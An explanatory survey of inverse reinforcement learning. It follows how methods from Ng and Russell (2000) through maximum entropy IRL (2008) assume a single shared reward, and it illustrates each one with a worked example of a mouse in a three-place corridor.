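# The single shared reward in inverse reinforcement learning, and the models that let it change

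## What inverse reinforcement learning infers, and from what

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of working out what an agent wants from a record of what it does. The agent may be a driver, an animal or a person teaching a robot. The record is a set of demonstrations, or trajectories, which are sequences of the situations the agent was in and the actions it took. From these, a researcher tries to infer a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation, or to each action in each situation, to measure how much the agent gains there. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function written by an engineer and uses an algorithm to search for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible.

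Ng and Russell brought the problem into machine learning in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They wanted to teach machines skills from an expert's behaviour and to find out what reward a natural system is pursuing. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) traces the problem to 1964, when Kalman asked whether one could recover the coefficients of a cost function by observing optimal control. In the 1970s, economists took up their own version, to infer people's preferences from their choices. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys both traditions. The largest published application Rawat and Rust know of is a model of route preferences with 360 million parameters, fitted to 110 million Google Maps trips.

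Cao and colleagues argue for inferring the reward instead of copying the behaviour, because a copy is only good for the environment it came from. Someone who knows the reward can also predict what the agent will do when the environment changes.

### A thirsty mouse in a corridor

Nearly all of this work describes the agent's situation as a Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a)$ that give the chance of landing in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, a reward $r(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. In IRL the researcher knows all of these except the reward.

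Much of the evidence on changing rewards comes from one experiment. Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration*, recorded where mice went as they roamed a maze. Ten of the mice were short of water and could find a water port at the end of one passage. Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, later turned the recordings into a Markov decision process with 127 states, one for each node of the maze, and up to four actions (stay, go left, go right, reverse). Every trajectory began at the home port.

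A simpler version of that maze is a corridor with three places in a row: home, a junction and the water port. In each place the mouse can step left (towards home), stay, or step right (towards the water), and a step into a wall leaves it where it was. The reward is 2 for every time step at the water port and 0 anywhere else, with $\gamma = 0.9$.

A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The value $V(s)$ of a state is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from there on, and the Q-function $Q(s,a)$ is the same total if the agent takes action $a$ first and acts well afterwards:

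$$V(s) = \max_a Q(s,a), \qquad Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, E\big[V(s')\big]$$

Here $E$ stands for the average over the possible next states $s'$, weighted by their probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a)$.

A mouse that stays at the port forever collects a discounted reward of 2 + 1.8 + 1.62 + … = 20. The junction is one step away, so its value is 0.9 × 20 = 18, and home has value 16.2. At the junction, stepping right has a Q-value of 18, staying 16.2, and stepping left 14.58. The best policy is to walk to the water and stay there.

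### Why the inverse problem has too many answers

Now hide the reward and keep the behaviour. The mouse walks to the port and stays; what does it want? Ng and Russell worked out exactly which rewards make a given policy optimal. If the reward $R$ depends only on the state, and $P_\pi$ and $P_a$ are the transition matrices for the observed policy and for always taking action $a$, the condition is

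$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \ \ge\ 0 \quad \text{for every action } a$$

The term $(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R$ is the value of each state under the observed policy. The inequality therefore requires that, in every state, the expected value of the next state is at least as high after the mouse's own choice as after action $a$.

If the reward is zero everywhere, this becomes 0 ≥ 0, which holds for any policy in any environment. The mouse's behaviour is therefore consistent with zero reward. Amin and Singh (2016) point out in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that more experiments cannot rule out the zero reward. An algorithm also cannot be guaranteed to recognise agents whose reward really is zero, because such an agent may behave exactly like a thirsty mouse, and an algorithm that recognised the agent correctly would then get the mouse wrong.

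Amin and Singh separate this trivial solution from two other sources of ambiguity. The first is that multiplying a reward by a positive number or adding a constant to every state never changes what the agent does, so the rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) represent the same preferences. The second is more serious, because rewards that represent different preferences can produce the same observed behaviour. Suppose the mouse in the corridor also likes the junction a little, with reward 1 there. It would still walk straight through to the port. An experimenter who blocked the port would see the difference, because this mouse would settle at the junction.

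### Choices with noise: the Boltzmann policy

The optimality condition has a practical flaw as well. An agent that always picks the best action never takes a wrong turn, so a single wrong turn in the data refutes every reward except those that make the turn as good as the alternatives. Real mice take wrong turns all the time. Most modern IRL therefore uses the Boltzmann policy, in which better actions are exponentially more likely:

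$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp\big(Q(s,a)/\sigma\big)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\big(Q(s,a')/\sigma\big)}$$

The scale $\sigma$ sets the amount of noise. As it shrinks to zero, the agent always takes the best action, and as it grows, the agent chooses at random. Many papers set $\sigma = 1$, so that the size of the rewards determines the amount of noise instead.

Economists and computer scientists derived this formula in different ways, but the mathematics is the same. In the economists' account, as Rawat and Rust describe it, the agent picks its best action but responds to momentary influences that the observer cannot see. If these influences follow a particular bell-like distribution (the extreme value distribution), the choices look Boltzmann to the observer. In the machine-learning account, the agent earns a bonus for keeping its choices random. Rawat and Rust find this odd as psychology, because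 it is unclear why anyone should care about the randomness of their own policy.

An agent that will choose noisily tomorrow should take that into account today, so the Q-function has to change too. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out the calculation, which goes by the name of soft value iteration. With $\sigma = 1$ and a fixed number of steps, it works backwards from the last one:

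$$V_t(s) = \log \sum_a \exp Q_t(s,a)$$

$$Q_t(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V_{t+1}(s')$$

$$\pi_t(a \mid s) = \exp\big(Q_t(s,a) - V_t(s)\big)$$

At the last step, $Q$ equals the reward. The only change from ordinary planning is that a "soft" maximum, the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, replaces the hard maximum. If the process has no last step, one drops the time subscripts and repeats the first two lines until the values stop changing.

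If the mouse is at the junction, $\gamma = 1$, and its visit ends after three more decisions, working backward from the last decision gives the probability that it steps right. With one decision left, no action can earn the mouse more reward, so all three have a Q-value of 0 and a probability of one third. Being in a place at that moment is worth the reward there plus log 3. With two decisions left, stepping right from the junction leads to a place worth 2 + log 3 and the other actions lead to places worth log 3, so the mouse steps right with probability $e^2/(e^2+2)$, or 79%. With three decisions left, the probability is 90%.

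The mouse heads for the water with probability 90%, 79% or 33%, depending on when it chooses, even though its reward stays the same. Gleave and Toyer note more generally that with a finite horizon, the policy may depend on time even when the reward does not. A change in behaviour over a trajectory is therefore not by itself evidence of a change in what the agent wants.

The Boltzmann policy disposes of the zero reward. In the corridor, zero reward now predicts that the mouse takes each action a third of the time, and a mouse that keeps turning towards the water refutes it. But a good deal of ambiguity is left. Cao and colleagues proved that for any Boltzmann policy $\pi$ and any function $v$ of the states whatsoever, the reward

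$$r(s,a) = \sigma \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s')$$

produces exactly that policy, with $v$ as its value function. A count of unknowns shows why. The corridor has three states and three actions, hence nine rewards. The probabilities in each state must sum to one, so perfect knowledge of the policy supplies only six numbers, and three stay free.

Setting $v$ to zero gives the simplest solution, in which the reward for an action is the logarithm of how often the agent takes it. This log-policy reward fits any behaviour perfectly but cannot predict how behaviour will change when the environment does. If someone dug a tunnel from home straight to the water port, a mouse that wants water would learn to use it, but a mouse with the log-policy reward would go on as before, because that reward depends on the movements themselves and not on where they lead.

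Researchers reduce this ambiguity by adding assumptions or data. Ashwood and colleagues, like many others, let the reward depend only on the state, which cuts the corridor's nine unknowns to three. Cao and colleagues show that observing behaviour under the same reward with two discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, determines the reward up to a constant. Both approaches still assume that the Boltzmann formula is right. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, analyse how far real behaviour can depart from the standard choice models before the inferred reward becomes wrong.

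### Two kinds of sameness

Everything so far has quietly treated the reward as one thing. To see where that enters, look at how a researcher scores a candidate reward against data. With $N$ trajectories, a reward with parameters $\theta$, and $a_{it}$ for the action in trajectory $i$ at time $t$, the likelihood of the observed choices is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \prod_{i=1}^{N} \prod_{t} \pi_\theta(a_{it} \mid s_{it})$$

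The states and actions are indexed by demonstration $i$ and time $t$, but $\theta$ has neither index. Leaving out $i$ assumes that every demonstration has the same reward, and leaving out $t$ assumes that the reward does not change during a demonstration. People often combine these assumptions in phrases like "a single fixed reward", but either can fail without the other.

A single shared reward assumes that the goal is the same across visits and stays the same within each visit. Either assumption can fail without the other. If one mouse is short of water and another is not, each may want the same thing throughout a short visit to the maze, but the two mice want different things. If a thirsty mouse always drinks first and then goes home to rest, its visits all look alike, but its goal changes during each one. Both assumptions fail for a mouse that gets thirsty again at unpredictable moments.

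Whether a change falls within a trajectory or between trajectories depends partly on how the researcher divides the data. The mice had seven hours of access to the labyrinth, and Ashwood and colleagues treated each visit that started from home as a trajectory, which gave them over a hundred per mouse. If they had treated the whole night as one trajectory, they would have had to describe differences between visits as changes within a trajectory.

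The choice of states also matters, because whether a reward changes depends on what the researcher includes in the state. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (2026) notes that a mouse in this experiment could collect water at most once every 90 seconds. The port therefore has value on one visit and none on another a minute later, even though the mouse is in the same place. If the state included the time since the last drink, one constant reward function could cover both visits. Changes in reward due to thirst could be handled the same way if thirst could be measured.

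Putting the subscripts back gives four possibilities. The table counts the unknown reward values in each for a dataset with 127 states and 200 trajectories, about the size of the one Ashwood and colleagues used. Each trajectory here has 20 decisions, which makes 4,000 in total.

| Reward | Parameters | Unknown values | What it means for the mice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reward | $\theta$ | 127 | Every mouse wants the same thing at every moment |
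| One per trajectory | $\theta_i$ | 25,400 | Goals differ between visits but hold for a whole visit |
| One shared time course | $\theta_t$ | 2,540 | Goals change during a visit, on the same schedule every time |
| A separate time course for each trajectory | $\theta_{it}$ | 508,000 | Goals change during a visit, whenever they change |

The 4,000 observed choices are too few to estimate 508,000 free parameters, or even 25,400. The models that relax the single reward therefore all add some other kind of sharing, usually a handful of reward maps that recur across trajectories or moments.

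Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*, sort earlier work along these lines. Multi-intention IRL (2011) infers several rewards but assigns only one to each trajectory. The dynamic IRL of Ashwood and colleagues blends a few reward maps using weights that drift over time, and all trajectories share one set of these weights. This assumes the trajectories follow a similar schedule, so Ashwood and colleagues used a clustering algorithm to select ones that did. Ke and colleagues' own model gives each trajectory its own sequence of hidden modes, such as seeking water or seeking home. So does *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023), which found a "thirsty" and a "tired" intention in the water-restricted mice.

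The classical methods all assume that a single reward explains all the demonstrated behavior. Those from 2000 to 2006 look for one weight vector under which that behavior beats every alternative, and those from 2007 to 2010 put one reward parameter in a likelihood of the behavior.

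## 2000 to 2006: one weight vector that must beat every alternative

Too many rewards satisfy Ng and Russell's optimality condition, including the zero reward. The earliest way around this was to prefer rewards under which the demonstrated behaviour beats the alternatives by a wide margin. Three papers developed this idea between 2000 and 2006, and a later review, *Inverse Optimization* (2021), groups them as max-margin methods. All three optimise the gap in value between what the demonstrator did and what it could have done instead. They use neither the Boltzmann policy nor a likelihood, so they assign no probability to any demonstration.

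### A linear programme over rewards

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell start with the case where the researcher already knows the whole policy, as a table with one action for each state. Call that action $a_1$ in every state. Jordan Alexander, in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, describes two preferences that Ng and Russell add to the optimality condition. They prefer rewards that make $a_1$ much better than the next-best action. They also prefer small rewards, and so subtract the sum of the rewards' absolute sizes, multiplied by a constant $\lambda$. This kind of penalty tends to set the reward to exactly zero in most states. The result is a linear programme, a type of optimisation problem that standard software solves quickly:

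$$\max_R \ \sum_{s} \min_{a \ne a_1} \big(P_{a_1}(s) - P_a(s)\big)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \ - \ \lambda \lVert R \rVert_1$$

Here $P_a(s)$ is the row of $P_a$ for state $s$. The reward must satisfy the optimality condition, and each state's reward can be at most $R_{\max}$ in absolute value. Without this limit, the margin could grow without bound, because doubling the reward doubles the margin.

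Suppose the mouse in the corridor always steps right, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and rewards limited to between −2 and 2. If $\lambda$ is 0, the solution is a reward of −2 at home, −2 at the junction and 2 at the port, which describes a mouse that hates every place without water. If $\lambda$ is between 1 and 1.9, the solution is 0, 0 and 2, which is the mouse's real reward, although the 2 comes from the limit. Above 1.9, the penalty outweighs the margin and the solution is zero everywhere. The mouse's behavior is the same in all three cases, so the difference comes from the choice of $\lambda$. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* (2025) analyzes how to choose $\lambda$ to get the sparsest reward that is not zero everywhere.

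The assumption that the reward never changes sits in the matrix inverse, which is shorthand for an infinite sum:

$$(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R = R + \gamma P_{a_1} R + \gamma^2 P_{a_1}^2 R + \dots$$

The first term is the reward now, the second is the expected reward one step later, and so on. The same $R$ appears in every term, whereas a reward that changed during a visit would need $R_0, R_1, R_2, \ldots$ $R$ has no index for the demonstration either, because this version has no demonstrations, only the table. If a mouse turned right at the junction on one visit and left on the next, the researcher could not fill in the table.

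Ng and Russell's third algorithm works from recorded trajectories. It replaces the table of rewards with a weighted sum of features, $R(s) = \alpha_1 \phi_1(s) + \dots + \alpha_d \phi_d(s)$, where a feature is any number that describes a state, such as a car's speed. According to The Gradient, the algorithm starts with random weights and one random policy. It estimates the value of the expert's policy and of the random policy by averaging each one's total reward over many trials, then solves a linear programme for the weights that maximise the expert's advantage. Ordinary reinforcement learning finds the best policy for those weights, and the algorithm adds it to the policies it compares with the expert's in the next round. Because the algorithm uses only the average over trials, their order doesn't affect the result.

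Ng and Russell tested all this on small problems. The programmer Shaz-5 rebuilt three of them in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Experiments*. The first is a 5 × 5 grid in which 30% of moves go in a random direction. In the second, a car has to reach the top of a hill with a reward of −1 per step, and the estimated reward is a weighted sum of 26 bell-shaped functions of the car's position. The third is a continuous version of the grid, a unit square with a reward only in one corner. Shaz-5 recovered a reward close to the true one on the grid and one with the right structure for the car. Each task had a single fixed reward, so none of these tests could have exposed a problem with sharing one.

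The method had other weaknesses. A lecturer at Brown University (2024) called the original algorithm for problems without a known model "not very practical/efficient but still important first step". *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that no earlier work guaranteed that a reward fitted to limited data would make the policy optimal in the true environment. Its alternative, based on a support vector machine (a standard method for separating two classes of points), did better than the linear programme on this criterion. The 2025 convex method also accepts recorded actions that contradict optimality, such as a mouse with two goals might produce, but it still fits one reward to them.

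### Feature expectations

In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) cared more about matching the expert's performance than recovering the expert's reward. Their example is highway driving, where a driver trades off following distance, speed, lane and many other factors. They could drive competently but did not believe they could write down the right weights for these factors.

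They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, $R(s) = w \cdot \phi(s)$, where $\phi(s)$ is a list of $k$ numbers between 0 and 1 and $w$ holds one weight for each. The expert tries to maximise this reward but need not succeed. The value of a policy then splits into two parts:

$$E\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, w \cdot \phi(s_t)\Big] \ = \ w \cdot E\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \phi(s_t)\Big] \ = \ w \cdot \mu(\pi)$$

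The vector $\mu(\pi)$ holds the policy's feature expectations, which are the average discounted totals of each feature under the policy. In the corridor, each place has one feature, which equals 1 when the mouse is there. A mouse that walks from home to the water and stays there has feature expectations of (1, 0.9, 8.1). With weights of (0, 0, 2), the policy's value is 16.2, the same value that ordinary planning gives for home.

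The first equality assumes the same $w$ at every step, and $w$ can move outside the sum only under that assumption. If the weights were $w_t$ instead, they would have to stay inside, and no single vector $\mu$ would be enough to compute a policy's value.

The index for the demonstration disappears when Abbeel and Ng estimate the expert's feature expectations from $m$ recordings:

$$\hat\mu_E = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \sum_t \gamma^t \phi\big(s_t^{(i)}\big)$$

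Everything afterwards uses only this vector, not the recordings. Shuffling the demonstrations cannot change the answer, because the order of terms does not affect a sum. Swapping the places that two mice occupied at step 5 of their visits also leaves the sum over $i$ unchanged. The same is true of any other step, so the average does not preserve which steps belonged to the same visit. If the visits had different goals, the average may not resemble any single visit.

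The algorithm then searches for a policy that comes close to this vector:

1. Start with any policy and compute its feature expectations, $\mu^{(0)}$.
2. Find the weights $w$, a vector of length at most 1, that give the expert the largest margin $t$ over every policy found so far: maximise $t$ subject to $w \cdot \hat\mu_E \ge w \cdot \mu^{(j)} + t$ for each policy $j$.
3. If $t$ is no larger than a small tolerance $\epsilon$, stop.
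4. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for the reward $w \cdot \phi$, add its feature expectations to the list, and return to step 2.

The constraint in step 2 has an index $j$ for the rival policies but none for the demonstrations. The weights change from round to round only because the search is still going on. Abbeel and Ng point out that step 2 is the problem a support vector machine solves, with the expert on one side and the rivals on the other. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* recasts the loop as a two-player game in which one player learns to tell the expert from the imitators and the other looks for a policy that passes as the expert.

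Suppose that in the corridor the first guess is a mouse that stays at home forever, with feature expectations (10, 0, 0). The largest margin comes from weights of about (−0.74, 0.07, 0.67). The best policy for these weights is to walk to the water and stay there, which matches the expert's feature expectations exactly, so the next margin is 0 and the algorithm stops. It has found the right behaviour, but its reward makes the mouse dislike home slightly more than it likes water, while the real mouse is indifferent to home.

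Abbeel and Ng are explicit that their algorithm need not recover the expert's reward, and their guarantee covers performance alone. Suppose a policy $\tilde\pi$ has feature expectations within $\epsilon$ of the expert's. For any weights whose absolute values sum to at most 1,

$$|w \cdot \mu(\tilde\pi) - w \cdot \mu_E| \ \le \ \lVert w \rVert_2 \, \lVert \mu(\tilde\pi) - \mu_E \rVert_2 \ \le \ \epsilon$$

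This holds for all such weights, including the expert's true ones, so nobody needs to know the true weights. The algorithm returns a list of policies, at least one of which does as well as the expert to within $\epsilon$. The designer can inspect the list and choose one, or mix the policies by drawing one at random at the start of each run.

The number of demonstrations matters too. Abbeel and Ng prove that the guarantee holds with probability $1 - \delta$ if

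$$m \ \ge \ \frac{2k}{(\epsilon(1-\gamma))^2} \log \frac{2k}{\delta}$$

With 64 features, an error of a tenth of the largest possible total reward, and 95% confidence, this comes to about 100,000 demonstrations. The proof uses a bound on averages of independent samples, here $m$ runs of one expert policy. Abbeel and Ng also allow for a reward that the features can only approximate, and the loss in performance then grows in proportion to the largest approximation error. But they write that error as a function of the state, so this does not cover a reward that changes over time.

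In their experiments, the algorithm needed far fewer demonstrations than the bound. The first used a 128 × 128 grid, which they divided into 64 blocks with one feature each. Each block had a 90% chance of carrying no reward, and 30% of moves failed. The algorithm approached the expert's performance after a few demonstrations. A baseline that copied the expert's action wherever it had seen one, and otherwise moved at random, needed many more. Two other baselines, which learned one rule for choosing actions in each block, never matched the expert's performance.

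The second experiment simulated a highway where the car drove at 25 metres per second, faster than all the other traffic. Fifteen features recorded its lane and distance from the closest car in that lane. One author drove for two minutes in each of five styles, giving 1,200 samples per style. The authors then ran the algorithm for 30 rounds on each style and picked a policy by inspection. The table gives the share of samples in which the car was in a collision, and the weight on collisions in the reward that produced the chosen policy.

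| Driving style | Collisions, demonstrator | Collisions, learned policy | Weight on collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid cars, prefer the right lane | 0% | 0.01% | −0.077 |
| Hit as many cars as possible | 11.7% | 13.3% | 0.234 |
| Right lane, leave the road to avoid cars | 0% | 0% | −0.106 |
| Drive off the road, return to hit cars | 6.0% | 5.7% | 0.108 |
| Middle lane, ignore other cars | 6.0% | 5.4% | 0.009 |

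The last two drivers spent the same share of their time in collisions, but only one was aiming for the other cars. The weights reflect this difference, and the driver who ignored other cars gets a collision weight near zero. Abbeel and Ng found that the weights generally made intuitive sense, but warned that their theory guarantees nothing about them.

These five styles represent different goals, and two of them assign opposite values to hitting a car. The method worked because the experimenters had sorted the recordings by goal and ran it separately on each group. They did not try it on recordings with mixed goals.

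### Many maps, one set of weights

Averaging feature expectations makes sense if all the demonstrations take place in the same environment. In *Maximum Margin Planning*, Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006) wanted outdoor robots to learn route planning from examples on many maps, with different starting points and destinations, and then plan routes on new maps.

In their method, each example $i$ has its own Markov decision process, with its own states, transitions and feature matrix $F_i$, which lists the features of every state-action pair. Ratliff and colleagues describe the demonstrated path by a vector $\mu_i$ of how often it uses each pair. The weights must then satisfy

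$$w^\top F_i\, \mu_i + \zeta_i \ \ge \ \max_{\mu \in \mathcal{G}_i} \big( w^\top F_i\, \mu + l_i^\top \mu \big) \quad \text{for every example } i$$

The set $\mathcal{G}_i$ contains every vector of visit counts that some policy can produce on map $i$. The vector $l_i$ measures how far a path strays from the demonstrated one, for instance by counting the places it visits that the teacher did not. The demonstrated path must therefore beat every alternative, and by a larger margin when the alternative is very different. The slack $\zeta_i$ is the amount by which example $i$ falls short of the required margin.

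The map, the path, the penalty for straying and the slack all have the subscript $i$, but the weights do not. The formulation also omits time, because $\mu_i$ counts visits without recording when they happened.

To find $w$, Ratliff and colleagues minimise the average slack over the examples, plus a penalty on the size of $w$. The order of the examples again makes no difference. In the simplest version, each round begins by planning the best path on every map, using the current rewards plus the penalty vector $l_i$. Calling these paths $\mu_i^*$, the algorithm then updates the weights with a step size $\alpha$:

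$$w \ \leftarrow \ w - \alpha \Big( \lambda w + \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \beta_i F_i (\mu_i^* - \mu_i) \Big)$$

The method lowers the weight of features that the planner uses more than the teacher does, and raises the weight of features that the planner uses less. The constants $\beta_i$ adjust for the length of each example. Any fast route planner can do the planning step, so the method works on maps too large for general-purpose optimisers.

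An example would have a large $\zeta_i$ if its teacher had a different goal, if the demonstration was clumsy, or if it depended on a feature nobody had recorded. The method has no likelihood, so it cannot be used to determine which of these explanations makes the path most probable.

Ratliff and colleagues also give an online version, which updates $w$ after each new example. The order of the examples can matter, because each correction depends on the current weights. The step size for the $i$-th example is $1/(i\lambda)$, which makes the weights proportional to a plain average of all the corrections so far. The newest example therefore counts for no more than the first, so the method is poorly suited to following a teacher whose goals drift. The theorem for this version assumes that a single vector $w^*$ satisfies the margin on every example. It bounds the total error over $n$ examples by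 $\lVert w^* \rVert \sqrt{n(1 + \ln n)}$, so the average error per example shrinks towards zero.

The meaning of $w$ also differs. Ratliff and colleagues think feature matching suits cases where the researcher believes that the agent is acting almost optimally for some reward. They aim only to reproduce the behaviour, and they take no position on whether a true reward explains it.

Ratliff and colleagues tested the batch method on route planning, using a grid laid over real terrain. One set of features came from laser readings collected by a helicopter. On terrain the learner had not seen, its routes often matched the teacher's, and those that did not still avoided buildings and grass. A classifier trained to predict the teacher's next step was right 70% to 85% of the time, yet its routes were poor. Costs based on regions that a person had labelled by hand also gave worse routes than the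 new method, even though that person had already seen the new method's cost maps.

In the other test, the features were colours from a single satellite image. Ratliff and colleagues trained the planner separately on two paths, so no single $w$ had to account for both. The planner learned to follow roads in a different part of the map after training on a path along a road, and it learned to stay among the trees after training on a path that kept to them.

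## 2007 to 2010: one parameter in the likelihood

Between 2007 and 2010, two groups of researchers introduced models that define a probability for the demonstrations given a reward, which the margin methods do not do. Both models use one reward for the whole dataset.

### Bayesian IRL

*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) addressed the ambiguity of the inverse problem by computing a probability for every possible reward $R$. By Bayes' rule, the probability of $R$ given the observations $O$ is proportional to $P(O \mid R)\,P(R)$, where the prior $P(R)$ expresses what the researcher believed about $R$ before seeing $O$.

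To get the likelihood $P(O \mid R)$, they make two assumptions about the expert. It is trying to maximise its total reward under $R$, and is not, for instance, acting at random to explore. It also follows a stationary policy, meaning that its choices do not depend on the time or on its earlier actions and observations. Given that, each state-action pair is independent of the others once $R$ is known, and the likelihood becomes a product:

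$$P(O \mid R) = \prod_{i=1}^{k} P\big((s_i, a_i) \mid R\big)$$

A mouse that walks to the port, drinks and goes home violates the stationarity assumption, because it turns right at the junction on the way in and left on the way out.

Each factor has the Boltzmann form:

$$P\big((s_i, a_i) \mid R\big) = \frac{1}{Z_i} \exp\big(\alpha\, Q^*(s_i, a_i; R)\big)$$

Here $Q^*$ is the ordinary Q-function, which assumes perfect choices from the next step on, and $Z_i$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The number $\alpha$ measures the researcher's confidence in the expert's choices and plays the role of $1/\sigma$. In the corridor, with a reward of 2 per step at the water and $\alpha = 1$, a mouse at the junction steps right 83% of the time, stays 14% and steps left 3%. Multiplying the factors gives

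$$P(O \mid R) = \frac{1}{Z} \exp\Big(\alpha \sum_{i=1}^{k} Q^*(s_i, a_i; R)\Big)$$

Ramachandran and Amir treat $Z$ as a constant that cancels when they compare two rewards. It does not cancel if one normalises over the actions available in each state, as in the corridor figures. $Z$ is then a sum that contains $Q^*$ and changes with $R$, so an implementation has to recompute it for each reward.

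Either way, the likelihood depends on the observations only through a table of counts. If $n(s,a)$ is the number of times the expert took action $a$ in state $s$, then

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} Q^*(s_i, a_i; R) = \sum_{s,a} n(s,a)\, Q^*(s, a; R)$$

The mouse maze has 127 nodes and up to four actions at each, so there are at most 508 counts, however many nights were recorded. Two datasets with the same counts lead to the same conclusions about $R$. For example, if one mouse turned right at the junction on all five of its visits and another turned left on all five of its own, their combined counts would match those of a single mouse that turned each way on five of ten visits.

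Ramachandran and Amir list the ability to use evidence from multiple experts as an advantage. But their model has only one $R$, so it can pool experts only by assuming that they want the same thing. The probability distribution over rewards does not remove this assumption. If the posterior has two peaks, the researcher is unsure which of two rewards produced the data, but under the model a single reward still produced all of it.

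#### Priors, and how the sampler works

The prior encodes knowledge about the task. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior for a researcher who knows nothing, a Gaussian or Laplacian prior if most states probably have negligible reward, and a Beta prior if a few goal states have high rewards and the rest have low ones. They prove that Ng and Russell's method for a fully known optimal policy gives the most probable reward under a Laplacian prior, so its penalty on large rewards amounts to assuming that most states have negligible reward.

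"Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning" (2007) uses the average reward under the posterior rather than the most probable one, because the posterior usually has several peaks. For a fixed policy, the value of a state is linear in the reward, so the policy's average value over the posterior equals its value under the average reward. The best policy for the average reward therefore has the smallest expected loss.

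No formula gives that average, so an algorithm called PolicyWalk estimates it by sampling. PolicyWalk moves through a grid of possible reward vectors and keeps track of the best policy for the current one. At each step it picks a neighbouring reward vector at random and checks whether the current policy is still the best one there. If not, it updates the policy with a few rounds of ordinary planning. If the new reward is more probable than the current one under the posterior, the algorithm moves to it. Otherwise it moves with a probability equal to the new reward's posterior probability divided by the current one's. The average of many samples approximates the posterior mean.

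With a uniform prior over $N$ states, Ramachandran and Amir prove that the sampler gets within an error $\epsilon$ of the right distribution in a number of steps proportional to $N^2 \log(1/\epsilon)$. The proof requires rewards no larger than about $1/N$. With $\alpha$ fixed, smaller rewards imply a noisier expert, though Ramachandran and Amir do not regard the limit as a real restriction, since multiplying a reward by a positive constant does not change the best policy.

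They tested the method on random environments with 10 to 1,000 states. One simulated expert learned its task by reinforcement learning, which they stopped before it reached the best policy. The other looked only a limited number of steps ahead. Bayesian IRL came substantially closer to the true reward than Ng and Russell's algorithm, and its policies lost less value. In a second test, on dungeon games in which neighbouring states tend to have similar rewards, a prior that encoded this similarity did better than the uninformed priors. Each simulated expert had one reward, so neither test covers experts with several.

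### Maximum entropy over whole paths

*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) builds on Abbeel and Ng's idea of matching the expert's feature expectations. Many distributions over behaviour match the same feature expectations, and Abbeel and Ng had no rule for choosing among them. Ziebart and colleagues chose the one with the highest entropy, which favours particular paths the least.

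They begin with environments in which actions have certain outcomes. Let $f_\zeta$ be the total of each feature along a path $\zeta$, and let $\tilde f$ be the average of these totals over the $m$ demonstrations. The problem is to maximise $-\sum_\zeta P(\zeta) \log P(\zeta)$ while keeping $\sum_\zeta P(\zeta) f_\zeta = \tilde f$ and making the probabilities sum to one. With a multiplier $\theta$ for the feature constraint and $\lambda$ for the sum, setting the derivative with respect to $P(\zeta)$ to zero gives

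$$-\log P(\zeta) - 1 + \theta \cdot f_\zeta + \lambda = 0$$

and therefore

$$P(\zeta \mid \theta) = \frac{\exp(\theta \cdot f_\zeta)}{Z(\theta)}, \qquad Z(\theta) = \sum_{\zeta'} \exp(\theta \cdot f_{\zeta'})$$

The multipliers are the reward weights. A path's probability grows exponentially with its reward, so paths with equal reward are equally likely.

The average log-likelihood of the demonstrations is then

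$$L(\theta) = \theta \cdot \tilde f - \log Z(\theta)$$

The derivative of $\log Z$ is the average of $f_\zeta$ under the model, so

$$\nabla L(\theta) = \tilde f - \sum_\zeta P(\zeta \mid \theta)\, f_\zeta$$

This is the observed feature count minus the expected one. If the mice spent more time at the water than the model predicts, the weight on water goes up. At the best $\theta$ the two counts match, so Abbeel and Ng's performance guarantee carries over. $L$ has no false peaks, so simple hill-climbing finds the best $\theta$.

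In a small example, a mouse starts at home in the corridor and makes two moves, each of them left, stay or right. Of the nine possible sequences, only right-right ends at the water. With one feature, which is 1 if the visit ends at the water, the probability of getting there is $e^\theta/(e^\theta + 8)$. If 12 of 16 recorded visits ended at the water, then $\tilde f = 0.75$ and the best fit is $\theta = \log 24$, or about 3.2. This $\theta$ is the same whether sixteen mice made one visit each and twelve reached the water, or one mouse made all sixteen visits and stopped going to the water after the twelfth.

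As in Abbeel and Ng's method, the data enter only through the average $\tilde f$, so the fitted reward does not depend on who acted, on which night or in what order. This average contains less information than the table of counts in Bayesian IRL, which determines the average but generally can't be recovered from it. With one feature per node, the maze recordings reduce to 127 average visit counts.

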